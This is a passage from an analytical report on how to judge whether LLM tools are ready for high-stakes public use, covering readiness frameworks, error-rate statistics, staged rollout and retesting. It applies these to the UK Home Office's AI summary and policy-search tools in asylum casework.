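| 4 | Technology validated in lab | 3: system development |
| 5 | Technology validated in relevant environment | 4: proof of concept on real data |
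| 6 | Technology demonstrated in relevant environment | 5: capability within a larger process |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in operational environment | 6–7: application development and integration |
| 8 | System complete and qualified | 8: ready for launch |
| 9 | System proven in operational environment | 9: deployment with monitoring |

The original scale fits language systems poorly. In NASA's example, the space shuttle's fuel cells stayed at level 9 while an engineer's idea for a major improvement started at level 1. An office that uses an LLM over the internet may not be able to keep the old design, because the vendor can replace the model under the same product name. Staff may rewrite the prompt, claimants may start sending photographs instead of typed letters, and reviewers may check less once the system seems reliable. The National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness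 Levels* reprints a NASA table with a separate column for software, but conventional software behaves much the same until somebody changes it. Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI model could reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

Lavin and colleagues' version deals with some of these problems. A system is rated at the level of its least mature part, and a panel reviews the work before each step up. Before launch, the team runs the model in shadow mode, on live data but without acting on the output. Any later change to a deployed component sends the system back to level 7 or earlier. However, this version assumes that the team builds its own system. An office that buys a product usually can't inspect the training data or the vendor's tests.

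### Three newer frameworks

Browne, a US Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, wrote their framework for the military. It has five dimensions:

- alignment: the system does what its commanders intend, within legal and ethical limits;
- justified confidence: tests give good grounds for trusting it;
- governance: somebody oversees it throughout its life;
- data readiness: its data cover the conditions in which people will use it;
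- human readiness: its operators know how to work with it.

A serious shortfall in one dimension can stop deployment, though leaders may knowingly accept a partial shortfall when the need is urgent. Browne and Bailey concede that deciding what counts as aligned enough is partly a value judgment. They argue that the framework can be applied with existing tools, but they report no trial of it.

Vasquez and colleagues propose a Unified AI Readiness Level, which depends on the most realistic setting in which somebody has shown the system working. Known weaknesses in six areas, such as the legality of the data or the definition of the task, then cap the level:

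level = min(level shown by tests, lowest cap)

A summarising tool that has worked in a pilot would be at level 7, but if the office's right to use the interviews is unresolved, the tool is capped at level 4. A project also isn't mature just because the model it uses is. A new benefits tool built on an LLM needs its own tests, even if millions of people use that LLM every day.

Vasquez and colleagues tested the scale by having language models rate ten graduate theses. The theses averaged 4.5, compared with 6.2 when a single model applied an earlier AI scale. The lower figure is more plausible for student projects, but no experts rated the theses, so the accuracy of either set of ratings is unknown. The scale also lowers a project's level for a weakness only if the project's description reveals it. This would be risky in a high-stakes purchase, because a vendor that says nothing about data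 quality is not marked down for it. An office that puts the burden of proof on the vendor should count missing information as a weakness.

Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, assess the institution that will use a system. They ask whether its approvals and working practices fit the system, whether it can get the data, have qualified people review the output and keep funding the system after the pilot, and whether the law permits the use. They work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre and draw on two projects in a large public school system.

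One project estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. The team collected its first data and began developing a model within two months. Expanding to more schools took more than six months longer, because the team had to negotiate access at several sites and fit the school calendar. The tool has run in about a dozen schools. Wider use depends partly on more representative data, people schools can refer children to, and legal terms for sharing health data.

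The other project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. The team started with a different project but abandoned it because the necessary data did not exist. Before wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see risk scores, validation against existing screening, safeguards against stigmatising labels and a formal route for referrals.

A more accurate model would not have removed most of these obstacles. A correct warning helps a child only if someone qualified can follow it up. Legara and colleagues therefore propose a framework that separates gaps that should block deployment from those that should limit it to a pilot and those that need monitoring. Their evidence comes from the two unfinished projects that inspired the framework, so we can't tell from it whether the framework predicts which deployments will go well.

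### Defining the use and its serious errors

None of these frameworks sets a tolerable error rate for a particular decision. An office that wants software to summarise disability interviews could work one out, and test against it, in six steps:

1. Define the use and the alternative it replaces.
2. List the serious errors.
3. Measure them on representative cases, overall and by group.
4. Test the system together with its users.
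5. Check that people can find and undo errors.
6. Widen use in stages, with rules for stopping.

The definition should name the model version, the prompt, the languages, the people who read the output and what they may do with it. It should also say what would happen without the system, because the same error rate can be good or bad depending on the alternative. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases that doctors had referred to specialists for written advice. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. Even the worst system therefore looks better than no advice, but it might look dangerous compared with a specialist who answers the same day.

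More than 80 per cent of the severe errors in that study were omissions, so a list limited to false statements would have missed most of them. The benefits office could define a serious error as any omission, invention or distortion that would change the decision under the rules. Two checkers should be able to apply the definition to the same summary and agree.

### How many clean cases are enough

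Suppose a tester checks *n* independent cases and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 clean cases. The last column of the table shows how easily a smaller test could miss a problem.

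| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If one serious error appears, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the tester needs about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight sets of AI safety test questions. The largest had 2,100 questions, too few to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

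The bound applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 150 of 3,000 clean cases come from dialect speakers, the upper bound for them is 2 per cent, 20 times the overall figure.

Similar cases also count for less than independent ones. With *m* cases in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between cases in the same cluster, the effective number is roughly:

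effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a vendor makes 3,000 test interviews by writing 25 variants of each of 120 stories, and results for variants of the same story have a correlation of 0.1, the interviews provide about as much information as 880 independent cases. The upper bound on the error rate then rises from 0.1 to about 0.34 per cent.

An error-free test is evidence of a low error rate in real use only if there is reason to think the test cases resemble real ones. Kaur found that the prompts in two common safety tests were more than three times as similar to one another as to real users' messages. The benefits office should therefore test the system on a random sample of its own files, including bad recordings and interviews held through an interpreter.

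The checkers must also be able to find the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero means little unless readers know how thoroughly researchers looked. If checkers notice only 80 per cent of serious errors, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), so 3,000 cases with no serious errors found support a limit of 1 in 800.

When failures are very rare, a random sample large enough to measure them may be too expensive. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) proposes sampling more heavily from the inputs on which a model tends to fail. Its tests used small models and school mathematics, where a program can generate endless variants of a question and mark the answers. An office could still oversample long or poorly recorded interviews, as long as it reweights the results to match its normal mix of interviews.

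### Testing the system with its users

A model's score when tested alone may be a poor predictor of how well people will do with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios. Some used one of three LLMs, and others used whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, a lower rate than among people without them.

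Users often left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. Even when a model did mention one, many users left it out of their answers. Exam questions and simulated patients did not predict these failures well. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but only a test with people can show whether they do.

Users can also make a system safer, so a model that is not ready to be used alone can still be useful to experts. In a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of a model's responses. The researchers considered it premature to use such a model alone, but cardiologists working with it made fewer errors overall.

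To test whether review works, the benefits office could give caseworkers summaries of closed files, some with planted errors, and measure the share of errors they correct in the time they would have in practice. To test whether errors can be undone, the office could pick 20 decided files at random and time staff as they find the summary, compare it with the transcript and reopen the decision. A system needs a much lower error rate if its errors can't be undone, as when an ambulance is sent to the wrong address, than if they are easy to put right, as with a late payment.

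### Comparing expected harm

A system can make more decisions right and still do more harm. Suppose the tests give these estimates for 10,000 disability claims, counting only errors that survive review:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors (benefit starts a few weeks late) | 900 | 500 |
| Grave errors (an entitled person is refused and gives up) | 20 | 60 |
| Right decisions | 9,080 | 9,440 |
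| Accuracy | 90.8% | 94.4% |

Let *w* be how many times worse a grave error is than a minor one. Then:

harm without the tool = 900 + 20w

harm with the tool = 500 + 60w

Total harm is the same with and without the tool when 400 = 40*w*, so *w* = 10. The tool reduces harm from 1,000 to 800 if a grave error is five times as bad as a minor one, but raises it from 1,900 to 3,500 if a grave error is 50 times as bad. Most people would probably say that losing a disability benefit for good is more than ten times as bad as getting it a few weeks late. On that view, the office should not use the tool in this form, even though it raises accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

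The office should repeat the calculation for each group and count other effects, such as shorter waiting times. The estimates need large samples. The office would need about 3,900 claims handled with the tool and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 20 and 60 grave errors per 10,000. In a pilot with 500 claims each way, it should expect one grave error without the tool and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

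### Widening use in stages

| Stage | What happens | Whom an undetected error could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Closed files | The tool summarises old interviews, and checkers compare the results with the transcripts | Nobody |
| Shadow run | The tool summarises new interviews, but caseworkers don't see the summaries | Nobody |
| Pilot | One team uses the summaries, and a second person rechecks every file before the decision | A few claimants, if both people miss the error |
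| Wider use | More teams use the summaries, and staff recheck a random sample | Any claimant outside the sample |

The office should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage, or going back, before it sees any results. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision systems, allows a verdict of "inconclusive" as well as pass and fail. Suppose the office tolerates serious errors in at most 0.3 per cent of summaries and finds one in 1,000. The observed rate is 0.1 per cent, but the upper bound on the true rate is 0.47 per cent, so the result is inconclusive and the office should stay at the same stage and test more cases. Once the tool is in use, the office also needs a limit on errors in the monthly recheck, above which it stops using the tool.

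### When a system is too immature

A system is too immature for a particular high-stakes use if any of these is true:

- nobody has measured its serious errors on cases like those it will handle;
- the upper bound on serious errors is above the agreed limit, overall or for a group it will serve;
- it would probably do more harm than the alternative;
- people can't find its errors in time to undo them;
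- the institution can't stop using it without abandoning the people who depend on the service.

The emergency translation system in Ohio failed the first test because its vendor had given the call centre no evaluation data. "Too immature" means that the evidence doesn't yet support this use, though the system may still be good. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) similarly treats a system as a prototype if it lacks most of the evidence required by a five-question checklist. If the system produces a score, the evidence should include applications whose right order is known, as in the résumé tests. If a group is too small for the office ever to collect enough cases, the office can keep the old procedure for that group, as long as its members don't wait longer as a result.

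Tests can establish how often errors occur and how many of them reviewers catch, but they can't settle value judgments about which errors count as serious, what rate is tolerable, how much worse a grave error is than a minor one, or how sure the office must be. Small changes in these judgments can change whether a system passes. In a demonstration of *RISED*, the same reliability result failed with a threshold of 0.05 and passed with one of 0.075. The framework's default thresholds are starting points for users to adjust.

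Kaur shows how to calculate the evidence needed before deployment from a stated judgement of how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and that the system is equally likely to be either. The test must then shift the odds towards "safe" by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means an error rate of 1 per cent and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 cases without an error. If "unsafe" means 0.1 per cent and "safe" is again half that, it takes 9,204. Someone who thinks needless delay is nearly as bad as deploying an unsafe system would need far fewer.

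### Retesting after an update

An update can raise average accuracy and still get cases wrong that the old model got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured such losses in models that judge how relevant search results are. Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash lost 2.3 per cent of the earlier model's correct judgments with one prompt, and replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 lost 6.7 per cent. Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3, as a buyer might do to save money, lost 21.8 per cent. Losses were higher with another prompt in nearly every model family.

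Suppose an update to the benefits tool raises accuracy from 95 to 96 per cent, but gets wrong 2.3 per cent of the summaries the old model got right. Of 10,000 summaries, the old model got 9,500 right, and the update gets about 218 of these wrong. Total errors fall from 500 to 400, but more than half of the 400 are new. Caseworkers who have learned where the old model failed will look for these new errors in the wrong places.

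An office can't reliably predict which cases a model will start getting wrong after an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested possible warning signs, such as the new model's confidence, and found none that worked best for every task. A model may also change without notice. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper's suggested explanation is a silent change in the vendor's infrastructure, though random variation in the model's output could also explain a single failure.

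The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed:

| Change | Test before relying on the output |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a return to an old one | Rerun a fixed set of cases, then do a new shadow run |
| New prompt or confidence threshold | Rerun the fixed set, and look for new kinds of error |
| New language, form or group of claimants | Measure serious errors on cases of that kind |
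| Less time or training for reviewers | Repeat the test with users |
| No announced change | Rerun the fixed set at regular intervals |

Software can run part of this testing automatically. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, built checks that consistently blocked unsafe versions of the prompt in a system for routing support tickets. The office should keep its fixed set of test cases private, so that the vendor can't tune the model to it, and compare results case by case as well as on average.

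If an update raises the rate of serious errors to 1 per cent, a fixed set of 300 cases has a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one, but the chance is only 26 per cent if the new rate is 1 in 1,000. After a change of model, the 3,000 clean cases from the old version no longer prove that serious errors are rare. Until a new shadow run replaces that evidence, the office should keep using the old version or go back to rechecking every file. Its contract should require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available long enough for the office to run the tests.

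## AI summaries in British asylum decisions

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, uses two language systems in its casework. Enough is publicly known about them to compare the ministry's preparations with most of these conditions for readiness.

Caseworkers decide whether a claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution, relying mainly on what the claimant said at interview and on conditions in the claimant's country. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the interview transcript, which can be 50 pages or longer. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat program that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on each country. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) names the company Methods Analytics as a partner in developing both. Because the tools write new text, either can leave out a fact that decides a claim, such as a second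 arrest or a region where the police don't protect converts.

### The pilots of 2024

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small pilots held between May and December 2024. The Home Office tested a summary tool in two eight-week pilots at the same two offices, and a search tool in one pilot at two other offices. Some caseworkers used a tool while a comparison group worked as usual, and both groups logged their cases.

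| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies from users | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Users who would continue with the tool | 65% | 54% |

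The 23 minutes saved were a 32 per cent reduction, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the caseworker wrote the decision.

Specialists read every interview summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9 per cent for being inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases without a summary. Even after this check, 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, and only 42 per cent thought they contained the right amount of information. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, but some caseworkers said this limited the time they saved.

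Reviewers also used Calibre, the Home Office's system for scoring casework, to check a sample of decisions from each group. A similar share passed in both groups, and the reviewers did not attribute any failure to either tool. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse. It recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages and evaluating the tools fully afterwards.

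The government told journalists that the AI summaries could save "44 years of time" but did not mention their errors, according to Campbell's article for the campaign group Foxglove, *The Home Office's new “ChatGPT-style” LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*.

### What the pilots could detect

The main weakness of the summary pilot is that caseworkers never saw the summaries the specialists had rejected. The result on decision quality therefore applies to summaries that an expert had already checked, and is little evidence of what happens when a caseworker receives a faulty one.

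The pilot was also too small to detect moderate harm. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspector's report, found that 54 per cent of decisions in the main asylum units scored as satisfactory in the year to October 2025. If the same share applied in the pilot and reviewers had scored all 429 logged cases, the share would have had to fall by about 16 percentage points, to 38 per cent, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting harm. The search pilot would have had the same chance of detecting a fall of about 13 points. Reviewers scored only a sample, whose size the Home Office did not publish, so the falls would have had to be larger than these for the same chance of detection.

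Grave errors are rarer and harder to detect. Calibre reviewers judged the outcome probably wrong, or found a grave error on a matter such as safeguarding, in 6 per cent of decisions. The summary pilot would have had the same chance of detecting a rise in that share only if it had reached about 17 per cent. Calibre may also be unreliable. Tuckett calculated 54 per cent and the Home Office calculated 62 per cent for the same period, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

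The Home Office acknowledged other limits. It had chosen the offices because they were available, the caseworkers reported their own times, and there were too few cases to compare outcomes for most groups of claimants. It excluded the second survey of summary users because too few people replied.

The Home Office interviewed 11 users of the summaries and 10 users of the search tool to find out whether caseworkers relied too much on the tools. None of the 11 thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of this, as in the hiring experiment where participants who had a low opinion of biased advice still followed it. Deliberately leaving information out of some of the summaries would have been a better test.

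Ministers say that caseworkers still read all the evidence. But Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes saved came from the time spent reviewing transcripts, and concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This goes slightly too far, because people can read a long document faster if they already know what it is about. Still, a saving of almost a third makes it likely that some caseworkers read less of the transcript, and the pilot did not measure how much they read.

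### From four offices to the whole country

The Home Office announced in April 2025 that it would expand the use of AI in asylum casework, according to *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, a report by the legal information service Electronic Immigration Network (EIN). By July 2025 every asylum caseworker had the search tool. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that caseworkers had received comprehensive training in the tool and could report problems to a dedicated inbox. There was no standard operating procedure.

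Tuckett's inspectors examined asylum casework in the second half of 2025 and reported that the search tool's effectiveness and reliability varied. Of the 138 caseworkers who gave an opinion in the inspectors' staff survey that summer, about 52 per cent agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, 15 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. The question covered any AI tool, not only the search tool. The inspectors also found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

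The summary tool went into national use on 27 April 2026. In an answer dated the following day, Norris said that the Home Office was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback.

### The failures in live use

Most of what the public knows about the use of AI summaries in real asylum cases comes from Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions. It spent six months collecting ministers' answers, letters and documents released under freedom of information law, with help from two members of Parliament. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the group published in October 2026, reports that Home Office specialists checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July.

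The specialists checked 203 summaries. Illingworth, who read the released documents, reports 139 passes and 45 failures (22 per cent). The remaining 19 were presumably flagged as doubtful, since summaries that fail or get a flag go to a second review. Specialists had reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed again. If the 203 were a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the first failure rate would be about 17 to 28 per cent. The 30 that failed twice are 15 per cent of the sample, with an interval of about 11 to 20 per cent.

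Both rates are above the pilot's 9 per cent, and Open Rights Group describes them as significantly higher, but the pilot and live use define failure differently. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. In live use, a summary fails if the specialist finds it unhelpful for getting to know the case or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. The marking form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not fail the summary.

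The new definition could raise or lower the failure rate. Accurate but unhelpful summaries now count as failures, although the pilot might have kept them. A readable, consistent summary can also pass even if it omits the claimant's torture, an omission that should have led the pilot to remove it. The figures therefore don't prove that the tool got worse after the pilot. Specialists rejected about one in five of the summaries they checked, and some of those they accepted may also have important omissions.

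The figure of 0.3 per cent is less certain. Illingworth explains that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the calculation uses the average of 17,515 cases the department handles each month, or about 70,000 in four months. The true share is probably higher, because some of those cases may not have needed a new summary and the tool was in national use for only the last few days of April.

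A random sample of 203 estimates the overall failure rate about equally well whether there are 7,000 summaries or 70,000, so checking only a small share is not a problem in itself. But 203 is too few to show which groups of applicants have more failures. If ten of the 203 summaries were for speakers of one language and all ten passed, the true failure rate for that group could still be as high as 26 per cent.

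Other checks would miss most failures. Caseworkers sent seven reports about summaries to the feedback inbox in four months. At a failure rate of 22 per cent, 32 summaries would contain about seven failures. The Home Office's regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but not the summary itself.

Even less information is available about the search tool. In April 2026 Norris said that specialists were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had stopped, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Caseworkers everywhere still use the tool, and the Home Office has published no error rate for it.

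Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools save time overall. According to EIN, the group calculated that monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. This is weak evidence against the tools, because the number of people waiting for a first decision had halved in the year to June, leaving fewer claims to decide, and staffing or the mix of cases may also have changed. But the department's overall figures do not yet show the savings from the pilots.

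### The official reply

The Home Office says that the tools only assist caseworkers, who make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation, that the department regularly monitors performance and that it will publish updated evaluations. Norris had told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim.

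If caseworkers follow that rule, they can correct a faulty summary from the transcript. But Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that nobody requires them to check the summary against the transcript. The summary may also anchor the judgement of a caseworker who reads both.

Working conditions make careful checking less likely. In the inspectors' survey, 84 per cent of caseworkers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2 per cent said quality. Caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42 per cent a year, typically after about 11 months in the job, so most caseworkers will soon have no experience of deciding claims without the tools.

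### The legal opinion and the regulators

Three barristers examined both tools in March 2026, before the summary tool's national launch. Their opinion, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), concludes that procedural fairness entitles claimants to know that AI is involved and to see the summaries, so withholding this information is likely to be unlawful. A summary that misstates a claimant's personal data, and that the claimant cannot correct, would also breach data protection law. If a caseworker relies on a summary that omitted or misstated an important fact, a court might overturn the decision.

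The barristers also argue that the Home Office has a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions and the risk of discrimination. They could not confirm that it had met its equality duties because it had not published its assessments. The Home Office says it completed equality assessments for the pilots. In an April answer, *Asylum*, another minister said that officials were updating the assessments and intended to publish them later (Tapp, 2026).

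The opinion is legal advice to a campaigning organisation rather than a court judgment, and several of its conclusions depend on how caseworkers use the tools. Its strongest argument is that claimants should be told about the tools, because the facts are not in dispute. In another of his April answers, Norris confirmed that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools. Claimants can correct the record of their interview but never see the summary.

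The barristers called on the borders inspector to examine the tools. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspector has since asked Open Rights Group for more information, but will not confirm which topics are being considered until next year's priorities are published. On 8 June, the data regulator allowed the Home Office to withhold information about how it evaluated the pilots (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The regulator is now investigating the department's refusal to explain how staff use the tools and what training they received.

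### The conditions for readiness

The table applies the six steps for showing readiness. Two steps are split because the evidence differs between their parts. "Unclear" means the public evidence is not enough to judge.

| Condition | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use and the alternative | Mostly met | Mostly met |
| List the serious errors | Not met | Unclear |
| Measure errors on representative cases | Partly met | Unclear |
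| Measure errors for each group | Not met | Unclear |
| Test the system with its users | Partly met | Partly met |
| Make errors easy to find and undo | Not met | Partly met |
| Widen use in stages | Partly met | Partly met |
| Set rules for stopping | Unclear | Unclear |

The Home Office defined its use of the tools reasonably well. It specified what each tool is for, ruled out decisions by a tool alone, and measured how long the same work took without the tools. It has not published the instructions it gives the model.

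Its list of serious errors for summaries is inadequate because a summary can omit a decisive fact without automatically failing. No comparable list for the search tool is public.

The 203 checks measured errors in real summaries, but the Home Office has not published how it chose which summaries to check. The pilot was too small to compare most groups of claimants, and no later results by nationality or language are public. For the search tool, the Home Office has published only users' opinions. In the pilot, 79 per cent of users were confident that the tool's answers reflected the country notes and 5 per cent were not. Outsiders cannot tell whether specialists later measured the tool's errors.

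Both pilots tested the tools with real caseworkers, but neither measured how many errors the caseworkers caught. At a summary failure rate of 22 per cent, about 2 in every 100 cases would go ahead with an uncorrected summary if caseworkers caught 90 per cent of the failures, and 11 in 100 if they caught half.

Errors are easier to trace in the search tool, which users said gave enough information and references for 82 per cent of their queries. The interview summaries had no references in the pilot, and the barristers found no sign that this had changed. A claimant who is refused can usually appeal to a tribunal that considers the evidence afresh, so a mistake can still be corrected. But appeals take time, and the number of new appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24. The claimant also has no way of knowing that a summary contributed to the refusal.

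The Home Office piloted each tool in two offices, then extended it to the whole country without publishing any intermediate test. It has not published a rule for stopping, if it has one. The department might have decided in advance that a 22 per cent failure rate was tolerable, or it might never have set a limit.

The evidence does not show that the summary tool was ready for national use, and the Home Office has not met its burden of proof for the search tool either, because information about it is missing. Nor does the evidence show that either tool has caused wrong refusals. Bot Mutiny mentions a judge who in July accused the Home Office of citing a document hallucinated by AI when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, but it is not known whether either tool was involved.

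Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. Based on the pilots' figures, suspension would add about an hour of work to each case, and some people would wait longer for protection. The case for suspension is stronger for the summaries, where specialists have found frequent failures, than for the search tool, whose users can open the original notes.

The pilot's main safeguard was to have a specialist compare each summary with a transcript. Restoring it would probably take more than the 23 minutes each summary saves. Sending claimants the summary along with the interview record would take less staff time, and many claimants have a lawyer who could help them check it. The Home Office could also include references in the summaries and count a summary as a failure if it omits a decisive fact.

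### What a newer model would fix

Open Rights Group says both tools use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and is far behind current models. Illingworth notes that no published government document names the model. Bot Mutiny's account of the WIRED report refers instead to GPT-4, from 2023, which OpenAI plans to retire in January. If the tools depend on GPT-4, the Home Office will have to replace it even if the department hasn't finished its evaluation.

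A current model would probably invent and misstate fewer facts and more reliably follow detailed instructions about what to include, so it might avoid many of the failures in the 203 checks. It would leave out fewer decisive facts if the instructions listed what matters in an asylum claim, but the Home Office would still need to count the omissions to confirm this.

Some of the problems have little to do with the model. GPT-4o can already link a statement to a transcript page if developers build the tool to do so. The Home Office decides whether to tell claimants that a summary exists and show it to them. A summary also can't include facts that never came up in the interview, and Tuckett's inspectors found interviews in which caseworkers asked claimants to limit their answers or failed to explore important facts.

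Replacing the model would also make the existing evidence out of date. The Home Office would need to check the new summaries against real transcripts, including those of interpreted interviews, to learn how often they fail. It would need to retest caseworkers too, because they may check less carefully once they hear that the tool has improved.
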